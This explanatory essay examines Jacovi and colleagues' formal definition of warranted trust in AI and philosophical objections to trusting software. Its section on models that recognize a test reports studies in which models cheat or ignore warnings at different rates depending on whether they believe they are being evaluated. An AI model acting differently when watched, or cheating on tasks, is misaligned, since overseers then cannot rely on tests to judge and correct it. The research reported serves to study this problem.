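Hiding the answers matters because a participant who can see them may judge each one on its merits without relying on the model. In both designs, Miller wants participants to have something to lose, such as a bonus payment.

He also describes a design by Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann that uses one model and varies the cases, some of which the model gets right and some wrong. It gives each person a trust score based on mutual information, written I, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about another:

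trust score = I(person's answers; AI's answers) / I(person's answers; correct answers)

(The original version divides both quantities by the time the person took, which cancels out if the time is the same.) A score above 1 means the person's answers follow the AI more closely than they follow the truth, which Miller treats as too much trust. A score of 1 is supposed to mean perfect calibration. But if the AI is always right, its answers match the correct answers exactly, so anyone whose answers carry any information scores exactly 1, including a person who never looked at the AI. The score measures agreement, as Miller himself objects, and cannot show what caused it.

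Miller's methods may work even in field studies where researchers cannot manipulate trustworthiness, though he concludes that they do not. The interventionist account does not require anyone to make the change on purpose, and scientists often learn from natural experiments, in which something alters one factor and leaves the rest alone. For example, suppose an unannounced update makes a translation program worse at Finnish without changing its appearance. Researchers who were already tracking users' trust could compare it before and after the update.

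### Which changes count

The definition requires only that it be "theoretically possible" to change the model's capability. On the weakest reading, the change need only be conceivable, even if no one could carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation discusses a similar case, in which the moon's gravity causes the tides. There may be no physically possible way to alter the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by some other route. The philosopher James Woodward argues that the causal claim still holds, because we can use physics to work out what would happen if only the pull changed. By the same reasoning, trust in a bank's secret credit model can be warranted or unwarranted even though no outsider can alter the model.

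The more serious difficulty is that almost any trust would disappear if a model failed badly and obviously enough. The doctor who trusts her program for its elegant screens may not notice if its accuracy falls from 90 to 75 percent, but she would soon stop trusting it if it were changed to diagnose every patient, including the men, as pregnant. Because at least one possible change to the model's capability would change her trust, her trust was warranted all along under the literal definition. Yet the paper uses trust like hers as its example of unwarranted trust, and claims that changing the model's ability to make good predictions would not affect it.

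Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows from their wording. The interventionist account has the same consequence, since it also counts X as a cause of Y if some value of X would make a difference. The definition does not specify the range of changes to which trust must respond. One could require trust to respond to changes that a model might realistically undergo, or to the change that matters for the contract. If the contract is "be right at least 90 percent of the time", that change is from just above 90 percent to somewhere below it. In the invented figures, Group 2's trust is unwarranted if the range is 60 to 90 percent accuracy, but might still be warranted if the range extended down to 5 percent.

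With a narrower range, the verdict depends on how much the user can observe. Suppose she learns the correct answer for 20 cases, and the model's mistakes are independent. A model with 90 percent accuracy will make two mistakes on average, and one with 75 percent accuracy will make five. About 23 percent of people using the worse model would see three mistakes or fewer, and about 13 percent of those using the better one would see four or more. Even a careful user who relies only on the record could therefore trust the worse model more. Her expected trust still responds to accuracy, so the definition can count it as warranted, but a test on a few people over 20 cases might well miss the effect.

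Some failures never become visible to the user. A loan officer finds out when a borrower defaults, but not whether an applicant she turned away would have repaid. Her trust would eventually drop if the credit model began to approve more bad risks, but if it began to reject more good ones, she would see nothing unusual and might even be pleased with the low number of defaults. Her trust that the model will keep out bad borrowers may be warranted while her trust that it will treat applicants fairly is not, and she may not realize that these are separate contracts.

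The timing of the change also matters. Suppose a patient trusts a diagnostic program because it did well in a hospital's trial last year. If the program had been worse then, the trial would have shown it and she would not trust it now, so its capability caused her trust. But if somebody damages the program tonight, she will trust it just as much tomorrow morning. The three-step test measures trust first and changes the model afterwards, so it would count her trust as unwarranted unless she had time to hear about new results. The definition doesn't specify a time, but the more natural reading goes by how her trust came about, and on that reading the test gives the wrong answer.

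A backup source of trust creates the opposite problem, in which trust has the right cause but would not change if the program were worse. The encyclopedia describes a gunman who shoots a victim while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died either way, yet the first gunman caused the death. Similarly, a surgeon might trust a program because she checked it against 200 of her old cases, while a persuasive colleague stood ready to win her over if the check had gone badly. She would have trusted a worse program too, so her trust is unwarranted if the definition is read literally. Interventionists deal with the gunmen by holding fixed that the second did not shoot, then asking what would have happened without the first shot. If we also hold fixed that the colleague stayed silent, the surgeon's trust does depend on how the program performed, and it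 counts as warranted.

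## Trust from an AI's reasoning and trust from its behavior

Users can't directly observe what a model is capable of, so for its capability to cause their trust, they have to learn of it through something they can observe. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the model's reasoning and extrinsic when it comes from the model's behavior. In their example, a patient may trust a doctor because he cites respectable studies for what he says, which is intrinsic trust, or because he has a long history of correct diagnoses, which is extrinsic trust.

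### Following the reasoning and agreeing with it

A user gains intrinsic trust only under two conditions:

- She correctly understands how the model actually reasons.
- That reasoning matches her priors, meaning the ideas she already has about how such a decision ought to be made.

The first condition excludes trust that comes from an unfaithful explanation. If the credit model based its decision on the postcode, a loan officer who is convinced by the explanation about low income has agreed with reasoning the model did not use.

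The second condition excludes people who have no relevant priors. Suppose a small decision tree, which is about as easy to understand as a model can be, recommends iron tablets whenever a patient's ferritin is below 30. A layperson who has never heard of ferritin can follow every branch but can't tell whether 30 is a sensible cut-off, whereas a blood specialist can. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that for tasks that need expert knowledge, a layperson will not gain intrinsic trust in a model, however simple it is.

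Priors can be quite modest. One of the paper's examples is that a model should not base any decision on the number of commas in a text. An explanation that shows only that commas made no difference is enough to check this prior, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. A long, accurate and readable explanation may cover nothing the user cares about. Jacovi and colleagues count a prior as relevant if it helps to uphold the contract. The comma prior is relevant to a contract about correctness because a model that judges film reviews by counting commas is using a shortcut that will probably fail on other reviews.

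They add that the patient need not understand the studies her doctor cites, as long as the studies are respectable and support his claims. But she probably knows they are respectable only from the journals' reputation, which depends on other people's judgment. The paper's main example of intrinsic trust therefore depends partly on extrinsic trust, and critics later questioned whether the two are distinct.

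### Trusting the test

Most people who use an AI never see its reasoning and judge it by its past performance. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in an evaluation scheme, which is the data, measures and procedure people use to infer how a model will behave. For this trust to be warranted, both the model and the scheme must be trustworthy. If a capable model passes a test that any model would have passed, the trust it gains is unwarranted, because a worse model would have gained it too.

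The paper explains a trustworthy scheme in two ways, as if they were equivalent. One is that the cases in the evaluation should resemble the future cases in which the user will depend on the model. The other is that only a model capable of keeping the contract should be able to pass. The second demand is much stricter, because a poor model can pass by luck even on perfectly representative cases. If the contract requires at least 90 percent accuracy and the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a model that is only 75 percent accurate has about a 9 percent chance of passing. With a pass mark of 180 out of 200, that chance falls below one in a million. No finite sample gives a complete guarantee, so a scheme can only be more or less trustworthy.

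An expert's verdict is the easiest evidence for a layperson to use. A patient who relies on that verdict has extrinsic trust in the model, even though the expert may have studied the model's reasoning step by step, because the patient has seen only the verdict. Jacovi and colleagues treat whether the expert deserves trust as a question about trust between people.

"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" treats the cases a model handles after its release as the most trustworthy sample of its general behavior. Often nobody knows the right answers to these cases, so developers have to rely on weaker signals, such as how many users complained. Developers also cannot choose the cases. If hardly anyone gives a translation program a lease to translate, its records contain little evidence of how well it translates leases.

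A test set is a collection of cases with known correct answers. Because people choose the cases, they seldom match real use, and a high score does not show that the model will do well everywhere. But developers can also choose cases to test one particular contract. For example, they might check that the model performs equally well on two large groups of people of different races. If it does, a user could have good grounds to trust the model not to discriminate by race, which overall accuracy would not provide.

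Anyone who relies on such data makes three assumptions. Take a program that looks for lung cancer in scans:

- The data are accurate and represent the cases that matter. This fails if the radiologists who labeled the scans missed some of the cancers.
- The world has not changed much since. This fails if the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different.
- The measure captures the contract. If 10 scans in 1,000 show cancer, a program that calls every scan healthy is right 99 percent of the time and misses all 10.

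Jacovi and colleagues want a good result on the measure to imply that the model can keep the contract, and a bad result to imply that it cannot.

### Cause and symptom

The paper presents extrinsic trust as the inverse of intrinsic trust. Reasoning that matches the user's priors makes a model trustworthy, and a trustworthy model then shows convincing symptoms:

reasoning that matches priors → trustworthiness → convincing behavior

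Jacovi and colleagues hold that an AI's reasoning and its behavior both lead to warranted trust, because each is causally related to trustworthiness. Similarly, a driver can infer that a road is icy from the freezing rain that fell on it or from the cars skidding on it.

Their own definition of warranted trust also requires trustworthiness to cause the trust. Extrinsic trust meets this requirement because if someone lowers the model's capability, the results get worse and the user has a chance to notice. In intrinsic trust, as the arrows show it, the reasoning causes both the capability and the trust, much as a company's large budget pays for both a good model and elegant screens. If an engineer could lower the capability without changing the reasoning, the user's trust would stay the same, so it would be unwarranted.

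The solution is to deny that reasoning and capability are separate. A program's ability to find cancers is largely a matter of how it processes scans, so nobody can change the ability without changing the processing, except by tampering with the input. A user who understands the processing will see the change. This solution seems right, but it gives up the first arrow, and it helps only users who understand the part of the reasoning that the ability depends on. Someone who has checked only that a model ignores commas will not notice if it gets worse in some other way.

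Few users could find out how a large network reasons without an explanation. Test results and authority produce extrinsic trust, so Jacovi and colleagues conclude that explanation "seems to be uniquely positioned" to produce intrinsic trust in general users. They think this may partly explain the recent interest in explainable AI. (Whether an explanation differs in kind from a model's other outputs is a separate question.) But general users are also the most likely to lack priors, like the layperson with the decision tree. An explanation can give them intrinsic trust where they already have views, for instance on whether a lender should consider postcodes. For a choice between two cancer drugs, most will have to rely on trial results or an oncologist's advice.

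### When the user is wrong about good reasoning

Under the formal definition, a model's trustworthiness depends only on its capability. But Jacovi and colleagues introduce intrinsic trust by stating that a model is "more trustworthy" when its observable decision process matches the user's priors. Taken literally, this means a change in the user's priors could make a model more trustworthy even if its capability stayed the same.

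Her priors may also be wrong. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A program that prescribed antibiotics for ulcers in 1975 would have cured many patients, but most doctors would have found its reasoning absurd. Judging the program by their priors, they would have considered it untrustworthy even though its capability made it trustworthy.

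The rule that a prior is relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract would exclude the belief about stress. But a doctor who holds that belief cannot tell that the rule excludes it, and the two conditions for intrinsic trust require only a match. The comma example has the same weakness. Jacovi and colleagues accept the prior "if the user truly perceives" commas as irrelevant, but the user could be wrong. Comma habits might be an excellent clue for a program that identifies who wrote an anonymous text.

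In all four hypothetical cases in the table below, a doctor has intrinsic trust in an ulcer program because she understands how it reasons and its reasoning has what she looks for. The program's contract is to recommend treatments that cure most patients.

| | The program can keep the contract | The program cannot keep the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Her priors are sound | It looks for the bacterium and prescribes antibiotics to patients who have it. Her trust is warranted. | It reasons in the same way, but the laboratory test it uses often misses the bacterium. Her trust is unwarranted. |
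| Her priors are mistaken | She trusts it because it asks about stress, but its test for the bacterium is what cures people. Her trust is unwarranted, though her patients recover. | It blames stress and prescribes rest to everyone. Her trust is unwarranted, and her patients stay ill. |

Her trust is warranted only in the top left case, where the reasoning she approves of is also what cures the patients. In the bottom left case, she would trust the program just as much if an engineer removed the test for the bacterium. The table leaves out the doctor with mistaken priors who reads an accurate explanation, learns about the antibiotics, and rejects a program that works.

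Two readings make the passage consistent with the definition. "More trustworthy" may mean that the user considers the model more trustworthy, which is the wording of the paper's doctor example. Or the contract may concern the reasoning itself. If a lender has promised to ignore postcodes, a model that ignores them keeps that contract whatever its accuracy, and a borrower who objects to the use of postcodes is right to check whether the model uses them. But if people treat a model's agreement with their priors as evidence that it will keep a contract about results, somebody has to check those priors against results, as doctors did when they found that antibiotics cured ulcers.

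### Internal and external trustworthiness in medicine

Starke and Ienca (2022) adapted the distinction for medical AI in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* and applied it to trustworthiness rather than trust. For them, an AI has internal trustworthiness especially when people can get an explanation of its reasoning and that reasoning aligns with human reasoning. Its external trustworthiness depends on how it behaves in a specific context, with support from rigorous evaluation and proper regulation. For example, a hospital gathers external evidence of fairness when it compares a program's outcomes across protected groups.

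Because the standard is human reasoning and not one user's priors, a single misinformed doctor cannot make a program less trustworthy. But a whole profession can be misinformed, as medicine was about ulcers, and internal trustworthiness would then favor the worse program. Starke and Ienca also hold that internal trustworthiness requires successful communication, so full disclosure is not enough. Two programs that reason identically could therefore differ in internal trustworthiness if one came with clearer explanations. Internal trustworthiness thus depends partly on the audience, unlike capability. Starke and Ienca warn that explainability can serve as a cover for poorly trained models.

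They then sort cases by whether the AI is trustworthy and whether the patient has a good reason to trust it. Past performance and proper validation are good reasons for a patient to trust a sound program, but convenience is not, and neither were the elegant screens that led the doctor to trust hers.

Starke and Ienca describe a program that recommends the right treatment for one cancer patient, in line with human judgment, but would be dangerous for others. They mention Watson for Oncology, which by their account suggested overly aggressive treatments. They call the single good recommendation intrinsically trustworthy. But a recommendation is an output, and a doctor who agrees with it may know nothing about how the program arrived at it, in which case she does not meet the first condition for intrinsic trust. They add that if she checks every recommendation against the guidelines, she is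 not trusting the program, because she never gives it any discretion. Her other patients are at risk if she checks one recommendation, finds it sound, and then lets the program decide for them.

### Models that recognize a test

A language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, which is now a problem for testing that the 2021 paper did not discuss. Researchers call the recognition "evaluation awareness", and some, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also use the term for the change in behavior. Distinguishing the two is useful, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes both from whether the model's output mentions the test.

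To measure recognition, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about whether a given transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that classed it as a test. For each model, they then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models reached between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did best in their family.

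Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depended on which model produced a transcript, as well as on whether the transcript came from a test or real use. Among the real transcripts, the source model accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation, enough to change how models rank.

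A model can also carry information about a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference in activity gave a signal that could separate real users' prompts from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to the honesty questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The signal may partly reflect topic and style, since test questions differ from ordinary requests in those ways too. But someone who only reads what these models write could easily miss any recognition there is.

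For extrinsic trust, a model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that tempts models to cheat on a task. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns a single artificial environment. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different task, where a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced bias in almost all the models.

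An experiment that altered a model's internal processing supports the same conclusion. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researcher Marius Hobbhahn discussed this experiment, which comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the experimenters suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

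An OpenAI study found the opposite pattern, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

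The models' guesses about what was being tested seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious planted instructions, perhaps because ignoring a warning then looks like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases and real cases match only approximately. However, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found something similar in one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits.

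These results violate the third assumption in both directions. Fable 5.2 looked more honest when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, and OpenAI's models looked less careful in the test than they were at work. A user therefore cannot mark down every test score by a fixed amount. She would need to know whether test awareness makes a particular model look better or worse on a particular contract, and developers do not always publish that. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's method linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts from automated audits, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the report gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

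The effect is not universal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a gap in compliance of more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models. It also cites work from 2026 that found that stated awareness had limited effect on behavior.

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test poses a problem for the definition of trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues thought capability was enough for AI because an AI has no intentions of its own. The test shows that this model is capable of behaving well, but the model resembles a person who can keep a promise and does so only when someone is watching. The definition can still cover this case if the contract states its context, for example "respect warnings in ordinary use". A test that the model recognizes then provides little evidence about whether it fulfills the contract.

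The problem affects all three sources of extrinsic trust to some extent. AISI has built a tool that simulates deployment more realistically, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. Records of real use avoid most of the problem, but they become available only after people have begun to rely on a model, and even in real use the OpenAI models sometimes mistook their work for a test. Experts often base their verdicts on the same tests as everyone else. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

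## The objection that software has no commitments to keep

Jacovi and colleagues took the term "contractual trust" from philosophers who tie trust to commitments. A credit model has made no commitments, even if the bank using it has committed to treating loan applicants fairly. Several philosophers conclude that nobody can properly trust an AI, and that people who say they do are only relying on it.

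Hawley's definition still allows for trust in an AI, but that trust rests on a mistake. The definition only requires the trustor to believe in a commitment, and that belief may be false. A user who thinks her chatbot has promised to keep a secret, and relies on it to do so, meets the definition. Tallant argued similarly in a later paper that people can trust objects such as ladders, but only by wrongly crediting them with the features of an agent.

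### Reliance without the right motives

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, compares two people who each depend on someone else. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan will work only if she does so again. Brendan has a chronic illness and goes to Dr. Smith, who has treated him for 15 years, confident that she can ease his pain. Brendan trusts Dr. Smith, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

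Hatherley offers two explanations of the difference between trust and reliance, and both imply that we rely on an AI rather than trust it, as in Jane's case. The first, from Russell Hardin, is about motives. I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. Hardin would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. The second is about obligation. When a patient trusts a doctor, the doctor has a duty to try to do what he trusts her to do, and he can blame her if she doesn't. If an AI's wrong diagnosis led to a patient's death, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital rather than the AI. Hatherley thinks we can rely on an AI, as we rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

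He admits that trust does not always create a duty. Someone might trust a friend who is a dermatologist to take out his wisdom teeth, but that wouldn't oblige her to do it. This suggests that a doctor's duties come largely from the role she has accepted. One of the later proposals applies this idea to AI.

Hatherley worries that AI will become better than doctors at diagnosis and that doctors will then have to defer to it. Patients would depend on AI, which they cannot trust, rather than on doctors they could trust. He accepts that little would change if AI remained a tool like the stethoscope, so his prediction depends on how much judgment doctors hand over to it.

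Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing AI with three accounts of trust, which Durán and Pozzi set out as follows:

- On the affective account, the trustee acts out of goodwill. A friend keeps your secret because she doesn't want to wrong you, and not because she would get into trouble for telling it.
- On the normative account, the trustee ought to do what the trustor expects, and is responsible if she fails.
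- On the rational account, the trustor simply estimates how likely the trustee is to do it.

An AI has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility, so it does not meet the affective and normative accounts of trust. It meets the rational account, but *In AI We Trust* classes rational trust as a form of reliance rather than trust.

Hatherley and Ryan wrote before the 2021 paper appeared, but Ryan's verdict would apply to it, since its definition comes closest to the rational account. The verdict is only partly right, because the definition does separate trust from reliance. Under this definition, Elizabeth no longer trusted the delivery company after her friend's text, although she still relied on it. However, the definition bases this distinction on what the user believes, and Ryan wants a distinction that explains why people can feel betrayed.

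Suppose Stan plans to burgle a house and is counting on its automatic alarm system to restart at nine every Monday, which leaves the house unguarded for a minute. He believes it will restart on time, knows he may go to prison if it doesn't, and accepts that risk. Jacovi and colleagues allow a contract to cover any function that somebody finds useful, so by their definition Stan trusts the alarm. But nobody owes him the restart, and the definition doesn't specify to whom a contract is owed.

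### A category mistake

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, from which Jacovi and colleagues drew their list of useful contracts. He called the guidelines' guiding idea, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense". In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) separates this criticism from Metzinger's other complaint, that the phrase is a marketing story invented by industry. A company might use a sensible concept for marketing, so the complaint about industry doesn't show that the concept is confused.

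Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the conceptual argument in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations toward the trustor.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is sound, they cannot be untrustworthy either. Zanotti and colleagues compare calling an AI trustworthy to giving a number a color.

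Some critics add that people should not talk of trusting AI even if such trust were possible. Durán and Pozzi report Joanna Bryson's warning that companies will try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their software. They also cite Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt, who fear that such talk could erode the deeper trust that patients place in doctors. These are predictions about how people will react to the word "trust", and conceptual arguments alone cannot confirm them.

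Philosophers who want to keep using the word "trust" for AI have answered the argument in several ways, and Durán and Pozzi find a weakness in each. Georg Starke and colleagues deny the second step by attributing a minimal kind of agency to AI. They model this agency on the Berlin key, which makes people lock up because they can remove it only after locking the door. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this kind of agency could support responsibility.

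Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò deny the first step. On their account, a doctor merely relies on a program while she is checking how well it works, and begins to trust it when she is willing to rely on it without checking. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things they never check, so it is unclear why the absence of checking should turn reliance into trust.

### Intent, capability and the developer

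In answer to the objection about motives, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) define an AI as any automation to which its user attributes intent, so whether a program qualifies depends on how the user sees it rather than on what it is. They treat the developer's intent as part of what shows up in the model's capability. Trust in the developer is trust between people, which their definition of trust in AI does not cover.

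One problem with defining AI by attributed intent is that the same program can count as AI for one user and not for another. A radiologist who regards a scan-reading program as a statistical formula attributes no intent to it. For her it is ordinary automation, and her confidence in it is not human-AI trust, even if she has tested it thoroughly. A patient who imagines a digital doctor inside the same program can have such trust. As users learn more about software and become better judges of it, their confidence may therefore stop counting as human-AI trust. Ryan considers this attribution of human qualities one of the main dangers of talking about trust in AI.

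The argument about capability is better. Suppose a developer wants to steer patients toward an expensive drug. He has to build that preference into the model, which then cannot keep the contract "recommend the best treatment". A careless developer might produce the same model by accident. The greedy developer deserves more blame from his customers, but patients should expect the same behavior from the model in either case.

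This works for a finished model. But suppose a company runs the program on its own servers and plans to introduce the preference next month. Today's model keeps the contract, and every test will show this. The plan doesn't harm a patient who needs one recommendation today, but a hospital that signs up for five years has good reason to ask about the company's motives. Jacovi and colleagues could let M stand for the model together with the company that maintains it, but then M would include people, and their goodwill would matter after all.

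If the contract binds only the developer, the AI may not be the trustee at all. In Hawley's account, the party that has the commitment also carries it out, whereas with an AI, the developer has the commitment and the model carries it out. Similarly, a father might promise a neighbor that his son will feed her cat, without having asked the son. The neighbor trusts the father to see to it, but she can only predict what the son will do. By the same reasoning, a user trusts the developer but only relies on the model.

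Freiman describes a family of views that trace trust in a technology back to people. On these views, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. The strong version holds that only people and institutions can be objects of trust, while the weak version holds that the technology can be one too, but that trust in it still traces back to the people behind it.

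The strong version is hard to maintain. Suppose a company releases a translation model that anyone can download, promises nothing, and then goes bankrupt. A translator who has tested the model for a year can still depend on it with good reason, although she no longer has a developer to trust. Durán and Pozzi mention the related difficulty that engineers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. A user might therefore trust the engineers completely and still not know what to expect from their product.

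Philip Nickel's account resembles the weak version. For him, a doctor trusts an AI when she gives it discretion over some question and expects it to work as it ought to. The developers are obliged to make sure it does, so the doctor trusts them through the AI. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear what or whom she really trusts. That may be because there are two things to trust, since the doctor needs to know both what the program can do and who will answer for it if it fails. The 2021 definition deals only with what the program can do.

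### Obligations from functions

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) looked for obligations that an AI could have without having a mind. As Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, explains, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfill one's obligations and argue that a tool gets its obligations from its functions. Tools have functions of two kinds:

- The design function is what the maker intended. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker meant it to cut.
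- The etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives cut well in the past, which was useful to people and helps explain why there are still knives.

When a program's etiological function conflicts with its designer's intentions, the etiological function usually prevails. A cancer program built to overlook common tumors would therefore break its obligations, even though it did what its designer wanted. A program can have obligations without making a promise, just as a heart ought to pump blood.

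Simion and Kelp treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. An AI is maximally trustworthy at a task if its disposition to meet these obligations is as strong as possible, and it counts as trustworthy if it comes close enough to that maximum. How close it must come depends on the context. A program that recognizes 95 percent of faces might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for checking passports.

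Carter thinks it would be uncharitable to object that machines cannot have obligations, because Simion and Kelp mean only the kind of norm that comes with having any function. That seems fair, but a heart has a function too, and nobody blames it for failing. Hatherley wanted a trustee whom people could blame, and having a function is not enough for that.

Carter's own objection is a dilemma about which functions count. He describes YouTube's recommender system as optimized to keep people watching, and cites research linking it to the spread of conspiracy videos. If every function counts, the system is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter finds unacceptable. Simion and Kelp could instead count only the function of representing the world accurately, which would cover programs that detect tumors or recognize faces. But this would exclude most other AI, including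 AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system whose function is to write useful code. Too many systems would then count as untrustworthy on their account, AlphaCode as well as the recommender.

Carter also excludes ChatGPT, on the grounds that OpenAI optimized it for fluent conversation over accuracy. He was writing in early 2023, and developers can change what they optimize for. If a company trains a chatbot partly on whether its answers are correct, the chatbot's function is at least partly representational. AlphaCode is a better example for his argument, since code can be excellent without describing anything.

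Another criticism is that a system may perform its design function well but serve its users badly. Suppose designers build one recommender only to hold people's attention, and it succeeds. They build a second to hold attention and also reduce political polarization, but it reduces polarization only slightly. The first fulfills its whole design function and the second falls short on part of its own, so the first would count as more trustworthy if judged by design function, which seems backwards.

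Critics who make this argument suggest deriving an AI's obligations from its role in a social practice, such as medical diagnosis. One purpose of a diagnosis is to help a patient decide about treatment, so somebody has to explain it to her. The program doesn't have to do this if her doctors can, but it acquires the obligation if they come to depend on it so heavily that they can no longer explain its diagnoses. This approach takes the patient's interests into account, but someone still has to decide what norms should govern the practice, which is a moral question.

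The formal definition of contractual trust avoids Carter's dilemma because it does not specify which contracts an AI ought to keep. YouTube's recommender may be trustworthy to the contract "keep people watching", which the company cares about, and untrustworthy to the contract "recommend accurate videos", which many viewers care about. A regulator would need some other basis for deciding which of these contracts to enforce.

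### One concept of trust or two

The disagreement may be only about what the word "trust" should mean. Philosophers who practice conceptual engineering ask which concept would be most useful, rather than which one people already use. Astronomers made this kind of choice in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto.

For trust, this method compares a narrow concept, which covers only agents with capacities like ours, with a wide one that also covers software. Either concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, account for our feelings when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. The wide concept does better on these tests than one might expect. C. Thi Nguyen, for instance, defines trust as relying on something without questioning whether it will come through. On his view, Kant's neighbors trusted him once they stopped wondering whether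 he would appear. This contradicts Baier, but it does identify when they stopped being wary. As for feelings, a violinist whose bow breaks mid-concert may well feel let down, although nobody has betrayed her.

Either concept can work if everyone knows which one is in use. Problems arise when people apply the wide concept but keep assumptions from the narrow one, such as that anything they trust can care about them or take the blame. Philosophers could prevent this by persuading people not to speak of trusting software, or by teaching them that trusting software doesn't imply it has goodwill. Keeping the wide concept has the advantage that people can also distrust software and say so.

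By this approach, the 2021 definition makes sense, because anyone may stipulate what they mean by trust in an AI. But the word "contract" makes the confusion that Ryan fears more likely. In everyday life a contract binds the parties who agree to it, so a user who hears that an AI keeps a contract may think the AI is bound by it.

Zanotti and colleagues prefer separate notions of trust in people and trust in AI. They think a single notion broad enough for both would lose what is distinctive about each. Both notions require reliability, something beyond reliability, and a trustor who is vulnerable and uncertain about the outcome. If a colleague holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, the extra element is her moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose. For an AI, it consists of ethically important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

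Their main example is a program that detects skin cancer. It may do very well in tests and still perform worse on dark skin, because its training images included too few dark-skinned patients. Durán and Pozzi go further with a network that reportedly identified criminals from their faces with 95 percent accuracy. They argue that even if the figure is right, a judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of his nose would violate his rights.

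Jacovi and colleagues can describe both cases without an extra element. The skin cancer program breaks the contract "be equally accurate for all skin tones", and the network cannot keep the contract "treat defendants according to what they did". They disagree with Zanotti and colleagues over whether such contracts are optional. For Jacovi and colleagues, a user may trust a program to be accurate without trusting it to be fair, whereas Zanotti and colleagues make fairness part of what trustworthy AI means. Fairness also differs from the colleague's obligation, which gives her a reason to hold on to the ladder, because it is one more property of the program that somebody has to test.

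### What would change in the formal definition

The proposals would alter different parts of the formal definition, in which a human H trusts a model M to keep a contract C.

| Proposal | What would change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hatherley and Ryan | "Trust" becomes "reliance", and "trustworthy" becomes "reliable" | The conditions themselves |
| Trust only in the people behind an AI | The developer replaces the model as M, and H must believe that the developer will make sure the system keeps C | Accepted vulnerability and perceived risk |
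| Simion and Kelp | C covers only what the AI's functions oblige it to do, and M needs a disposition to do it, not just the capability | H's perception, vulnerability and risk |
| Choosing a wide concept | Nothing in the formula, but its users must state that it implies no goodwill or blame | All the conditions |
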